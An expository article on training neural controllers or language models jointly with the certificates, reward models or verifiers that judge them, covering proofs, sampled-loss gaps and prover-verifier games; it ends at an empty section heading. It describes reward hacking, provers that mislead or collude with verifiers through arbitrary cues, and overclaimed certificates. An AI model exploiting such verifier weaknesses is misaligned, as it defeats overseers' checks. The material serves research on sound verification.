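# Risks of training safety certificates jointly with the policies they certify

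## What it means to train a policy and its certificate together

In learning-based control, the controller of a robot or vehicle is often a neural network, and a second network is used to certify that the controller is safe. Engineers commonly train the two together. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model against a second network that scores its answers, and keep updating the scorer during training. In both cases the second network changes along with the one it evaluates, so its approval after training may no longer mean that the behaviour is safe or correct.

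In *SABLAS*, Qin, Sun and Fan (2022) trained a simulated delivery drone to fly through a city among 1,024 others. Eight numbers describe the drone's state: three for position, three for velocity and two for tilt. One network, the controller, reads those numbers and the states of the eight nearest drones, then sets the vertical thrust and angular acceleration. A second network, the barrier function, reads the same inputs and returns a single number, which should be negative in every dangerous state and never drop below zero during a flight. Training alternates between flying the drone to collect states and adjusting both networks to reduce a single loss, which adds up four measures of error. Three measure how badly the second network breaks the conditions that define a barrier function. The fourth measures how far the controller strays from a simple one that heads for the goal and ignores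 collisions.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) similarly trains a language model that solves mathematics problems together with the reward model that scores its answers. The language model writes several answers to a problem. For each one, the reward model takes the problem, a reference answer and the language model's answer, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the language model toward the answers that scored above the group's average. In the same step, the reward model is trained on pairs of answers. Each pair contains an answer that a rule-based program has matched to the reference and a version of it that another language model has rewritten to reach a wrong result.

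The drone's controller and its barrier function are trained to minimize the same loss, so a change in either can make up for a fault in the other. In Cooper, by contrast, the language model is trained to earn higher scores, while the reward model is trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using *outside labels*, which are judgements of correctness that come from neither network.

The *policy* is the system being judged, either a controller that maps states to actions or a language model that produces answers. A *verifier* accepts, rejects or scores the policy's behaviour, and may be an ordinary program, a mathematical solver or a trained network. A *certificate function* is a function over a system's states that proves a property such as safety or stability if it meets stated conditions at every state. A *reward model* is a network that developers train to score a policy's outputs;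 they then train the policy to raise that score. In principle, anyone can check whether a certificate function is correct, because its conditions are explicit and the property follows from them by proof. A reward model has no such conditions, and its high score is a prediction that the answer is good.

### The conditions

Take a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x, u), where u is the action. Once a policy π picks the action, the rate is f(x, π(x)) and depends on the state alone. For any smooth function V of the state, the chain rule gives the speed at which V changes as the system moves:

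dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x))

The gradient ∇V(x) gives the slope of V in each direction, f gives the system's velocity in each direction, and their dot product multiplies each slope by the matching velocity and sums the results. This sum is called the derivative of V along the dynamics, or the Lie derivative. It can be computed from V, the current state and the dynamics, without simulating future states. Because f depends on the policy, training can change the derivative by changing either the policy or V.

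A *Lyapunov function* proves that the system settles at a goal state. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. V(x) = 0 at the goal.
2. V(x) > 0 at every other state.
3. dV/dt < 0 at every state except the goal.

Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) suggest in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that V can be thought of as a generalised energy: a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. Often the conditions hold only in some neighbourhood of the goal. The proof then covers a bounded set of the form V(x) ≤ c inside that neighbourhood, because a system that starts in the set can never leave it. The states from which the system is sure to reach the goal make up its *region of attraction*. The certified region is the part covered by a proof, and it can be much smaller.

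A *barrier function* B separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In the form that Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use, its conditions are:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. dB/dt + B(x) ≥ 0, so that B may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero.

If the third condition holds everywhere, then B at time t is at least e⁻ᵗ times its starting value. It started at zero or above, so it never turns negative, and the system never enters an unsafe state. Yu and colleagues, like Qin and colleagues, impose the third condition only where B ≥ 0. The argument then needs a further proviso, that the gradient of B does not vanish on the boundary where B = 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace that version to a theorem Nagumo proved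 in the 1940s. (Many authors, Dawson and colleagues among them, flip the sign and make the safe side negative. Nothing of substance changes.)

A cart on a track illustrates the third condition. The cart's position is x, and the policy π sets its speed. It always starts at x ≤ 0, and everything past a wall at x = 1 is unsafe. The function B(x) = 1 − x meets the first two conditions. The third becomes π(x) ≤ 1 − x, so the cart's speed toward the wall can't exceed its distance from the wall. A cart with a constant speed of 0.5 breaks this condition as soon as it passes x = 0.5.

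### Why people train the two together

The theory of Lyapunov functions is more than a century old, yet there is no general method for finding one. For linear systems, standard software solves for a quadratic V. For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares programming makes the search tractable, but it scales poorly with the number of state variables and, as Dawson and colleagues note, has difficulty when the controller is also unknown. For other systems, engineers relied on intuition and some luck. Neural networks offer another approach, in which one turns each condition into a penalty for violating it, averages the penalties over many sampled states, and uses gradient descent to reduce the average.

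The survey by Dawson and colleagues is the usual overview of this field. It covers Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics (which prove that a controller can track any path the system is physically able to follow). Dawson and colleagues credit *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) with the first joint training of a policy and a Lyapunov function.

The penalties can also train the policy. A certificate condition depends only on one state and the direction of motion there, not on the whole future trajectory, so training can correct the policy at every sampled state without waiting for a crash. Dawson and colleagues describe researchers combining these penalties with imitation of an expert controller or with an ordinary reward, or using them alone.

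Joint training can also steer the policy toward behaviour that a proof can cover. A policy that engineers fix in advance may be safe and still have no certificate that anyone can find. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, learn both at once because a barrier function learned without regard to the policy may stop being valid once that policy controls the system. Chang and colleagues obtained larger regions of attraction with joint training than with a fixed linear controller. Shi and Li (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, trained on the same kind of mathematical bounds that the later verification computes, and got controllers that were quicker to verify and had larger certified regions. Yu and colleagues state that joint training guides the search toward a correct certificate but does not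 guarantee that either network is correct.

A verifier can be frozen, retrained periodically, or trained jointly with the policy. A *frozen verifier* keeps its parameters fixed while the policy trains against it, so its mistakes persist and the policy can learn to exploit them. Hong and colleagues describe language models that found output patterns that score well whether or not the answer is right. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In periodic retraining, developers pause training at intervals, gather new judgements of the policy's latest behaviour, and update the verifier before resuming. *Joint training* updates both in the same run, either in one loss or in alternating steps. It leaves the policy less time to exploit any particular flaw, which is why Hong and colleagues adopted it. But it also allows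 *co-adaptation*, in which the policy and verifier change in response to each other so that acceptance rises without any improvement in the property it is meant to show.

### Training signal and evidence

A verifier can guide changes to the policy during training and later provide evidence that the policy is fit for release. Training can tolerate much more error than release, since a signal that is right most of the time still improves a policy. Dawson and colleagues point out that even unverified certificates make useful supervision. Evidence for release, however, has to hold even at states that nobody sampled.

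The worry about joint training is that the same network is used both to train the policy and to show that it is safe. Training raises the network's score for the policy over thousands of steps, and someone then cites that score as proof that the policy is safe.

Control researchers mostly keep learning a certificate separate from verifying it. Chang and colleagues paired their learner with a falsifier, a solver that searches the state space for violations. If it finds none, the conditions are guaranteed to hold throughout the domain it covers. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same division between "an imprecise Learner and a formal Verifier". *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still calls joint synthesis and formal certification challenging. In *Joint Learning of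 Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) searched numerically for states that would invalidate their learned functions and found none, but added that this "is not a formal certificate".

A loss can soundly both guide training and verify the result if it is constructed correctly. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual loss, which looks at finitely many points, with one that bounds the barrier function's values over whole sets of states. When that loss reaches zero, training has produced a proof that the conditions hold everywhere they need to. The system in that paper was fixed, with no policy to learn. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies a similar bound to a controller and certificate learned together,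 for systems subject to random noise. In both methods, the bounding procedure has no trainable parts, so training cannot weaken it. In effect, the *final check*, a test of the finished result by a procedure that was not itself trained, runs inside the training loop.

### How certification loses its meaning

The certificate may be false. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) names two causes. The chosen family of networks may contain no valid certificate, or the loss may fail to enforce the conditions across the whole state space. The cart shows how the second can happen. If it drives into the wall at a constant 0.5, no true barrier function exists. But a network can return +1 at every sampled position short of the wall and −1 at every sampled position beyond it, staying flat at each sample and dropping suddenly between two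 of them. If the third condition is imposed only where B ≥ 0, every sampled penalty is zero, and the cart still crashes. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. When Yu and colleagues tested a drone controller and barrier function learned by the SABLAS method, the third condition held less than half of the time.

A certificate can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but guarantees very little. Pauli and Barreau prove that their controller is stable in some neighbourhood of the goal. The proof works for any setting of the trained parameters, because a conventional linear controller supplies nearly all of the control close to the goal. The theorem does not specify how large the neighbourhood is, and to prove stability across the whole state space, one must verify a further condition after training. Researchers who want a useful certified region therefore have to aim explicitly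 for a large one. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), for instance, first trains the controller and Lyapunov function on counterexamples, then adds a second training stage to enlarge the region.

The verifier may instead accept nearly everything, so that acceptance no longer depends on the policy. The drone's loss, as Qin and colleagues print it, allows this. A function that equals zero at every state incurs no penalty on any of the three certificate terms, whatever the controller does, even though it violates the requirement to be negative in unsafe states. Nothing suggests that their training ended there, and the problem is easy to fix. Jin and colleagues, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues, include a small margin in the loss they want to reach zero, which rules out the zero function. Reward models have no such simple fix, but one can use outside labels to measure the *false-positive rate*, the share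 of wrong or unsafe behaviour that the verifier accepts.

### What the evidence can show

The value of any experiment depends largely on what the verifier learned from, whether anything independent checked the finished policy and certificate, and whether the system that passed the check is the one that runs. The last is easy to overlook. Qin and colleagues, for example, trained their drone among stationary neighbours but tested it among both stationary and moving ones. Similarly, a proof about an equation of motion applies to a real aircraft only to the extent that the equation describes how the aircraft moves.

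Theorems about certificates establish what follows from a valid certificate, however it was obtained. They don't establish whether a particular network is a valid certificate. Theorems about games between a policy and its judge show where learners with stated aims and abilities can end up. They can show that a failure is possible, or that it is impossible under the assumptions, but not how often it occurs in real training.

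Control experiments that use a solver come closest to a direct test, because a solver can establish that a jointly trained policy and certificate meet the required conditions throughout a region of the modelled system. These experiments have stayed small because they need so much computation. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues knew of no effective method for networks of more than about 100 neurons. Experiments that only check samples or observe the system as it runs can handle larger problems. They can find violations and estimate how common they are, but cannot rule them out.

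With language models, it is useful to compare the verifier's verdicts with outside labels. If the verifier accepts more outputs while measured correctness stays flat, something has gone wrong. Running the same policy against a frozen verifier and one that keeps being updated helps to show whether the updates are to blame. Such results hold for the tasks and models the researchers tested. Developers' own reports describe full-scale training, usually without a comparison run, so they are better evidence that a failure occurred than of what caused it.

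## What the mathematics of certificates guarantees, however they were found

There is a good argument that joint training can't harm a certificate function. If the function meets its conditions at every state, the property is proved, whether an engineer guessed the function, a solver computed it, or gradient descent shaped it alongside the policy. On this view, the two networks can adjust to each other during training without weakening the proof.

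### The proof

Suppose V meets the three Lyapunov conditions throughout a domain D, and c is a level for which the set of states with V ≤ c is closed, bounded and inside D.

A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to be rising as the trajectory crossed the boundary V = c, and V is falling there.

The state must also approach the goal. V keeps falling but can't go below zero, so it tends to some limit L. Suppose L were greater than zero. The state would then stay in the band where V lies between L and c. That band doesn't contain the goal, so dV/dt is negative throughout it and has a largest value there, −m, with m > 0. V would fall by at least m per unit of time and would be below zero after time c/m. That is impossible, so L = 0. Since V is zero only at the goal, the state must approach the goal.

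The barrier argument is shorter and follows from the bound of e⁻ᵗ times the starting value. Both proofs use only the finished policy and the finished certificate function.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, build a method on this fact. They train neural controllers for linear systems in simulation, using a procedure they describe as heuristic. They then freeze the controller and search for a quadratic Lyapunov function that fits it. With the controller fixed, this search is a linear matrix inequality, a kind of problem that standard software solves reliably. If a solution exists, the controller stabilises the system, and the guarantee is "independent of the optimizer" that produced it. If the search fails, they go back to training. They write that without such a check, the result should be called simulation evidence, not a certificate.

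### What the proof assumes

The proof needs the conditions to hold at every state in the domain, the equation of motion to be correct, and the certified level set to lie inside the domain.

Even when a certificate's conditions hold throughout a domain, the proof covers only the level sets that fit inside it. Suppose the domain is a square in which x and y both run from −1 to 1, and V = x² + 100y². A state that moves from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.1, 0.5) lowers V from about 82 to about 26 but leaves the square. The conditions have not been checked outside the square, so V may rise again. The level sets that fit inside are those where V stays below 1, and they fill a thin ellipse with about 8% of the square's area.

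In a discrete-time model, a state can also jump over the boundary. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli handle this by adding an outer region containing every state the system can reach from the domain in one step. They find the smallest value of V in the part of that region outside the domain, and certify only level sets below that value. A step from a certified set out of the domain would then have to raise V, which the decrease condition rules out.

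Their experiments also illustrate the premise about dynamics. They replace the pendulum's continuous equation of motion with steps of 0.05 seconds, so the proof applies to the stepped model. A physical pendulum also differs from that model in friction, mass and sensor noise. If engineers can bound such errors, they can sometimes compensate for them by imposing stricter conditions. Dawson and colleagues describe a tightened barrier condition that still works when the measured state is off by a known amount, but in 2022 they knew of no published work that had learned a function that meets it.

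In practice, even the requirement to check every state has an exception. At the goal dV/dt is zero, and close to it the value is so small that it causes problems for numerical solvers. Chang and colleagues therefore leave a tiny ball around the goal unchecked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do the same, and note that the check then doesn't establish convergence to the goal itself. This gap is usually harmless, because a robot that stops within a millimetre of its target is close enough.

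Joint training bears mostly on whether the conditions hold at every state, because its loss normally measures something weaker.

### The worst case and the average

Chang and colleagues write the ideal objective as a search for the policy and certificate whose worst violation is smallest:

inf over V and π of sup over x in D of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)²]

The supremum (sup) picks out the state with the largest violation, and the infimum (inf) is the smallest value that any choice of the two networks can achieve. Finding the worst state is expensive, so for training they use the *empirical Lyapunov risk*, an average over N sampled states:

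(1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt at xᵢ)] + V(0)²

Every true Lyapunov function provably has zero risk, so a certificate-policy pair with positive risk is not valid. But zero empirical loss "does not guarantee that the certificate is valid", as Dawson and colleagues write.

One reason is that a violation can lie between the samples, as it did with the cart. Another is that the theorem needs strict inequalities, but the penalties begin only when V is below zero or dV/dt is above zero. Setting V = 0 everywhere therefore gives zero loss, even on the worst-case objective, just as the zero function did for the drone. Chang and colleagues' solver rejects this function because it searches for states where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also discourage flat functions during training, by penalising V wherever it fails to exceed a small multiple of the distance from the goal (up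 to a cap).

A sampled loss can also be zero when the conditions fail at some of the samples. This can happen with the loss that Jin and colleagues print, which averages over the samples before applying the penalty. If the third barrier condition fails by 1 at one sample and holds with 3 to spare at another, the average satisfies the condition and the penalty is zero. Jin and colleagues give this kind of reason for needing a separate verification step: the sampled loss is a relaxation of the one they want.

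Sampled losses are still useful. In *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (2026), every controller trained on a sampled grid loss for a single pendulum later passed formal certification, compared with 20% of those trained with no certificate in the loss. On small, smooth systems, training with a sampled loss often leads to a valid certificate, but the loss can't be used to identify the cases where it doesn't.

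### A system that gets stuck

A one-dimensional system shows how this happens. The state x lies between −1 and 1, the goal is 0, and the policy sets the velocity directly, so dx/dt = u(x). Almost everywhere u = −x, which moves the state toward the goal, but a fault in the policy makes u = +0.1 for x between 0.45 and 0.55. On either side of this interval, u returns to −x along a ramp 0.01 wide.

A state that starts at 0.9 moves down until it meets the bump and stops just above 0.55, where the velocity passes through zero. Every state that starts above about 0.45 ends at this point, except one that stays balanced exactly on the lower edge of the bump. The goal is never reached from more than a quarter of the starting points in the interval.

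Suppose we train with V = x² and samples at multiples of 0.2. Since dV/dt = 2x·u(x), its value at every sample is −2x², which is never positive. V is zero at the goal and positive at the other samples. The empirical Lyapunov risk is therefore zero, so there is no violation for training to correct.

Suppose someone adds a sample at 0.5. There dV/dt = 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.1, and with twelve samples the risk rises to about 0.008. If V were frozen, training could remove the violation only by changing the policy, but joint training can also change V. The derivative is the slope of V times u, and the state is moving to the right at 0.5, so the derivative becomes negative if V slopes downward there. V then has a small hill near 0.45 and a dip near 0.55. The loss returns to zero, but the state still gets stuck, now at the bottom of the dip.

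One function of this kind is hard to detect. Let V(x) be minus the integral of u from 0 to x. Its slope is −u, so dV/dt = −u², which is never positive. V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. It climbs to about 0.099 at the top of the hill, drops to 0.088 in the dip and then rises again. The empirical risk of V is zero for any set of samples, however dense. The worst-case objective is also zero, because V fails only at the two points where u = 0, and there dV/dt is zero when it should be negative.

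The strict check rejects this candidate and would reject any other. At a resting point the state's velocity is zero, so dV/dt = 0 whatever the slope of V. The whole interval can be certified only by repairing the policy, so a full check makes the flexibility of V harmless.

Training could remove the penalty at 0.5 by changing either u, which is 0.1 there, or the slope of V, which is 1. The derivative is their product, so it is ten times as sensitive to a change in u as to an equal change in the slope. If gradient descent could adjust the two numbers directly, it would mostly repair the policy. Real networks adjust them through shared weights, so either change could dominate. Even a repair to the policy may be incomplete, because the penalty disappears as soon as u at 0.5 is no longer positive, and the rest of the bump can remain.

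### What more samples can and can't find

With the original V = x², dV/dt is positive on about 5% of the interval. If sixty states were drawn at random after training, at least one would fall in that part with a probability of about 96%. More generally, if there are no violations among N random states that were not used in training, one can be 95% confident that violations occupy less than about 3/N of the region sampled, whether or not the pair was trained jointly. But this bounds only the size of the bad region, which for the bent V is two isolated points.

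A margin makes those points easier to find. If the loss requires dV/dt to be below −0.001 away from the goal, the bent V fails on two intervals, each about a thousandth of a unit wide. A random sample would still miss them nearly every time.

Sampling whole trajectories works better here, because the system's motion carries the state to the place where V stops falling. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) analyses this approach, in which V is fitted to meet its condition with a margin along n observed trajectories. The probability that a new trajectory from the same distribution of starts breaks the condition then shrinks roughly as k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters in V. In the stuck system, if the condition requires V to keep falling in proportion to its value, every start above 0.45 eventually breaks it. But Dawson and colleagues point out that the analysis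 covers only systems already known to be stable, and that nobody had extended it to a controller learned alongside its certificate.

A grid of samples can prove that a condition also holds between them if one knows how fast the condition can change. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much it can change per unit of distance. If dV/dt is −0.32 at a sample and its Lipschitz constant is 75, it must stay negative for about 0.004 on either side. Those are roughly the figures for the sample at 0.4 with V = x², where the constant is large because the ramps beside the bump are steep. A grid with a spacing of 0.2 therefore proves almost nothing. A grid fine enough to prove anything near 0.4 would put about a dozen samples on the bump and expose it.

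The number of points such a grid needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Jin and colleagues verified their certificates with 500 points per set, even for a drone model with six state variables, where 500 points amount to fewer than three per dimension. With that spacing and their margin of 0.0001, the argument is valid only for functions that are almost flat.

Some violations do no harm. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, proved that a system can still approach the goal if V rises in a few small patches, provided that the motion never stops outside the goal. Their example is a system that spirals inward in two dimensions. Inside a disc of radius 0.01 the inward motion weakens, and within about 0.0001 of the disc's centre it turns outward. The rotation carries the state through the disc before V has risen much, and V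 then continues to fall. The theorem guarantees only that the state reaches a smaller level set, and in the example each patch where V rises, or falls too slowly, can cover only about 0.02% of the ring under study. Liu and colleagues require that the motion never stop because a system can stay forever at a state where its velocity is zero, as it does near 0.55.

In one dimension, a trajectory cannot go around a region where V rises. With V = x², dV/dt can change sign away from the goal only where u does, so every such region has a resting point at its edge. This makes the stuck system a harsh example, but it shows that the share of states where a condition fails can be a poor guide to how much of the system's behaviour goes wrong. With violations on 5% of the interval, or at two points, the policy fails from more than a quarter of its starting states.

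### True certificates that cover little

The same system has a valid certificate on the smaller domain |x| ≤ 0.4. There, V = x² strictly satisfies every condition away from the goal, and the level set x² ≤ 0.16 is the whole domain. This certificate covers 40% of the interval. One for |x| ≤ 0.01 would be equally valid but cover only 1%.

Part of the shortfall comes from V and part from the policy. All starting states from −1 up to nearly 0.45 reach the goal. A lopsided V, equal to x² for positive x and about 0.19x² for negative x, has a level set from −1 to 0.44, so it certifies 72% of the interval without any change to the policy. Certifying the remaining 28% requires a better policy. Joint training can make both improvements, but the basic loss does not reward them, since the 1% certificate and the 72% certificate both have zero loss.

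In higher dimensions, too, the certified region can be much smaller than the domain checked. For a pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified the decrease condition over a square of angles and angular velocities with an area of 576. The certified region averaged 132, or 23% of the square, for their best network design and about 25, or 4%, for their worst. They then checked successive rings outside the square without retraining either network, and the best design's average rose to 821. The policy had already been stable over a much larger region than the first certificate covered. A small certified region is therefore weak evidence either for or against a policy.

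Researchers add terms to the loss to reward large regions. Chang and colleagues add one that compares V with the distance from the goal, which controls how quickly V rises and so how far its level sets extend. Dawson and colleagues warn that a network can fit such a term at the expense of the certificate conditions. In the stuck system, even a small weight can cause this. Suppose the loss subtracts w times the claimed share of the interval. Going from the true claim of 40% to a false claim of 100% lowers the loss by 0.6w, while the violation at 0.5 adds about 0.008. Any w above about 0.014 therefore makes the false certificate score better than the true one. A repaired policy would score better still, but training may not find it. A strict check at the end would reject the false claim, so the term would only have wasted time, but if the sampled loss is the only test, the term rewards overclaiming.

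### The property somebody chose

A valid certificate proves the property defined by its conditions, which may not be the property its users care about. A common example is a certificate that proves stability but not safety. Jin and colleagues trained a pendulum controller with only a Lyapunov-like function, a variant that certifies arrival at a set of goal states. The pendulum reached its goal but passed through unsafe states on the way. In the same experiment on a cart balancing a pole, four of five simulated trajectories entered unsafe states. When they also trained a barrier function, the simulated trajectories reached the goal and avoided the unsafe states.

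A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety, since B = c − V is a barrier function for the level set V ≤ c. The proof requires the level set to contain every starting state and no unsafe one. The Lyapunov conditions don't involve unsafe states, so they don't make this likely.

A proof of safety covers only the states that someone has listed as unsafe. *Training with Hard Constraints*, for example, guarantees a minimum probability of reaching a goal set without entering an unsafe set, but the user supplies both sets, along with the starting states, the domain and the probability. The stuck system can also pass a safety check. Suppose it can start anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9, and the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 0.95. Then B(x) = 0.93 − x meets all three barrier conditions at every state in the interval, including on the bump. The policy is provably safe, yet the system still gets stuck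 near 0.55 from more than a quarter of its starting states. If stopping there turns out to be dangerous, the certificate remains valid and doesn't reveal the danger. Further training won't correct the omission, because the policy and the barrier function are both trained on the same list, and a solver that checks them uses it too.

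## What game theory says about a policy and a verifier that learn from each other

Engineers can write down the conditions a barrier function has to meet, and a solver can check them. No one can write complete, checkable conditions for a worked solution in plain English, or for a program that has to do what a customer described. In those cases the verifier is a learned model, and no solver catches its mistakes. Whether its approval is evidence that an output is correct depends on how training rewards the policy and the verifier. Game theory studies where those rewards lead if each does as well as it can against the other.

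### Three ways to reward the pair

If training rewards both networks whenever the verifier accepts, a verifier that accepts everything gets the maximum reward whatever the policy does. The zero function satisfied the certificate terms of the drone's loss in the same way.

Rewarding both networks for true verdicts rules this out, but the verifier still doesn't have to check anything. A policy that can solve the problem can signal the right verdict with an arbitrary cue, such as opening every correct answer with the same word, and the verifier can learn to read that cue. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes such "cheating" between a network that selects part of an image and another that classifies the image from that part alone. If pictures of boats and of islands all contain both sea and sky, the selector can show sea for every boat and sky for every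 island. The classifier is then always right without ever seeing a boat or an island. The paper's remedy is to add a second selector that tries to mislead the classifier, which can't tell which selector chose the part it sees.

The remaining design rewards the policy for being accepted by the verifier and the verifier for being accurate. The verifier must therefore learn from a policy that gains by misleading it. Cooper, the mathematics system described earlier, roughly follows this design.

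### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this design into a formal game. They call the policy the *prover*. A problem x has a true answer y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover sees x and sends a message z. The verifier sees both and assigns a probability p to each answer. Their losses are:

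- verifier: the average of −log p(y | x, z)
- prover: the average of −log p(1 | x, z)

The verifier's loss depends on the probability it gives the true answer, while the prover's loss depends on the probability the verifier gives "yes". Each loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The players therefore have the same loss and cooperate when the true answer is yes, but are opponents when it is no.

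The aim is a verifier that is both complete and sound. It is *complete* if some prover can convince it of "yes" whenever "yes" is correct, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of "yes" when the answer is "no". Soundness therefore requires a false-positive rate of zero against every possible prover, including those nobody has trained.

In one of their experiments, each image is a 10-by-10 pixel grid containing one small plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so it needs advice on where to look. After training, the prover sends the location of the plus if it is blue. If the plus is red, the prover points to whichever patch looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejects the claim.

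A verifier could reach high accuracy during training by relying on an arbitrary signal instead of learning to check. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. In a second test, they optimised the messages directly. On the plus task, the verifier accepted every true claim in both tests. It rejected all the false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim in both tests, which gave it a score of zero. Anil and colleagues call this score both "precision" and "specificity". It must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision. The game's figures are favourable because they come from the best checkpoint among four training runs, and the verifier's performance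 fluctuated throughout.

### Who commits first

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other gives its best reply. The leader chooses its strategy with that reply in mind.

A simplified game shows why the difference matters. Half of all claims are true, and only true claims have proofs. The verifier's payoff is the share of claims it judges correctly, and the prover's payoff is the share the verifier accepts.

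| | Prover attaches a proof if one exists | Prover always sends the same empty message |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts only valid proofs** | 100% correct, 50% accepted | 50% correct, 0% accepted |
| **Verifier ignores messages and tosses a coin** | 50% correct, 50% accepted | 50% correct, 50% accepted |

The top left and bottom right cells are both Nash equilibria. In the bottom right, the prover gains nothing by attaching proofs that the verifier won't read, and the verifier gains nothing by reading empty messages. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches it to a communication channel that learning agents ignore. Anil and colleagues call it a coordination problem, because neither side can start a useful protocol alone.

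The prover can even do better when the verifier ignores its messages. If 60% of claims were true, such a verifier would do best by accepting every claim, and would be right 60% of the time. The prover would then get all its claims accepted, compared with only 60% if it gave honest proofs, even though acceptance would carry no information about which claims are true.

If the verifier commits first, it does best by committing to accept only valid proofs. The prover's best reply is then to supply them, so the verifier is always right, whereas it would be right only 50% or 60% of the time if it committed to ignoring messages. Babbling is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

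When the prover commits first instead, under the logarithmic losses, it does best by telling the verifier nothing. If it sends proofs only for true claims, the verifier learns to give false claims a probability near zero, which makes the prover's loss on them very large. If it sends the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than give every claim a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is about 0.69 per claim. Anil and colleagues call this strategy "flood-the-zone". They compared eight orders of play, which also differed in when the players see the problem. Only the two in which the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, guarantee a sound and complete verifier at equilibrium. A verifier that sees the problem first can commit to the right answer for that one case without learning to check anything.

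### Why a verifier that leads must be sound

The proof assumes that the verifier has a strategy available that is both sound and complete. If the verifier commits to that strategy, the prover can't get any false claim accepted and does best by proving the true ones. The verifier's loss is then zero, the lowest possible, so this is an equilibrium.

Suppose instead that the verifier commits to a strategy that isn't sound. Then some message gets a false claim accepted, and the prover's best reply includes that message. The true label for the claim is 0, so the verifier's loss is positive. If the strategy isn't complete, the verifier doesn't fully accept some true claim whatever the prover sends, and its loss is again positive. The verifier could have reached zero loss in both cases by committing to the perfect strategy, so neither strategy is optimal. Every verifier-leading equilibrium must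 therefore be sound and complete.

The second half of the argument depends on the label, because without it the verifier would not be penalized for accepting a false claim. The game explains how a verifier can learn to use an untrusted policy's messages, but the correct answers have to come from outside the game. For instance, language models trained on a majority vote among their own answers, instead of on outside labels, can earn full reward by agreeing on a wrong answer.

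The argument also assumes that a perfect verifier is available and that the prover finds the best message for every problem. Real judges make errors, and in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) examined verifiers that may randomise and err. They count a proof system as valid if its worst-case error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1. They state that, under the losses Anil and colleagues use, being an equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. To show that it isn't necessary, they give a valid system in which the prover can still gain by changing its messages. Their example to show that it isn't sufficient, as printed, assigns the prover a reply that it could improve on, so it isn't an equilibrium, but a simpler case shows that an equilibrium can be invalid.

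Suppose 99% of claims are true and the verifier can either accept everything or use a test. The test accepts 90% of true claims and, even against the best prover, rejects 60% of false ones. Accepting everything is right 99% of the time, while the test is right about 90% of the time. A verifier rewarded for average accuracy should therefore commit to accepting everything, even though it has a useful test. This could easily happen during training, since the share of correct answers rises as a policy improves.

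Hammond and Adam-Day solve this by replacing the average with the worst case. The verifier's loss becomes its error rate on the true claim it handles worst plus its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. In the example, accepting everything now has a loss of 1, and the careful strategy has a loss of 0.5. They prove that, with this loss, a pair is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium.

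They also trained language models to judge whether a program met its written specification. Another model had inserted a subtle bug into half the programs. The provers were versions of GPT-4o, and the verifiers were versions of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The labels came from human-written solutions and test cases. In the two most accurate set-ups, the verifier could question one or two provers over several turns, and its accuracy was around 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone. In most set-ups, there were also fewer programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

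Two of the verifiers, however, accepted too few programs at the start and then accepted even fewer. Training kept only the attempts where the verifier's verdict was correct, so a verifier that mostly rejected programs was trained mainly on its own correct rejections. Replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in some attempts greatly reduced the problem. A verifier can therefore collapse even when its labels are accurate, if its own verdicts determine which labels it is trained on.

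### Helpful and sneaky provers

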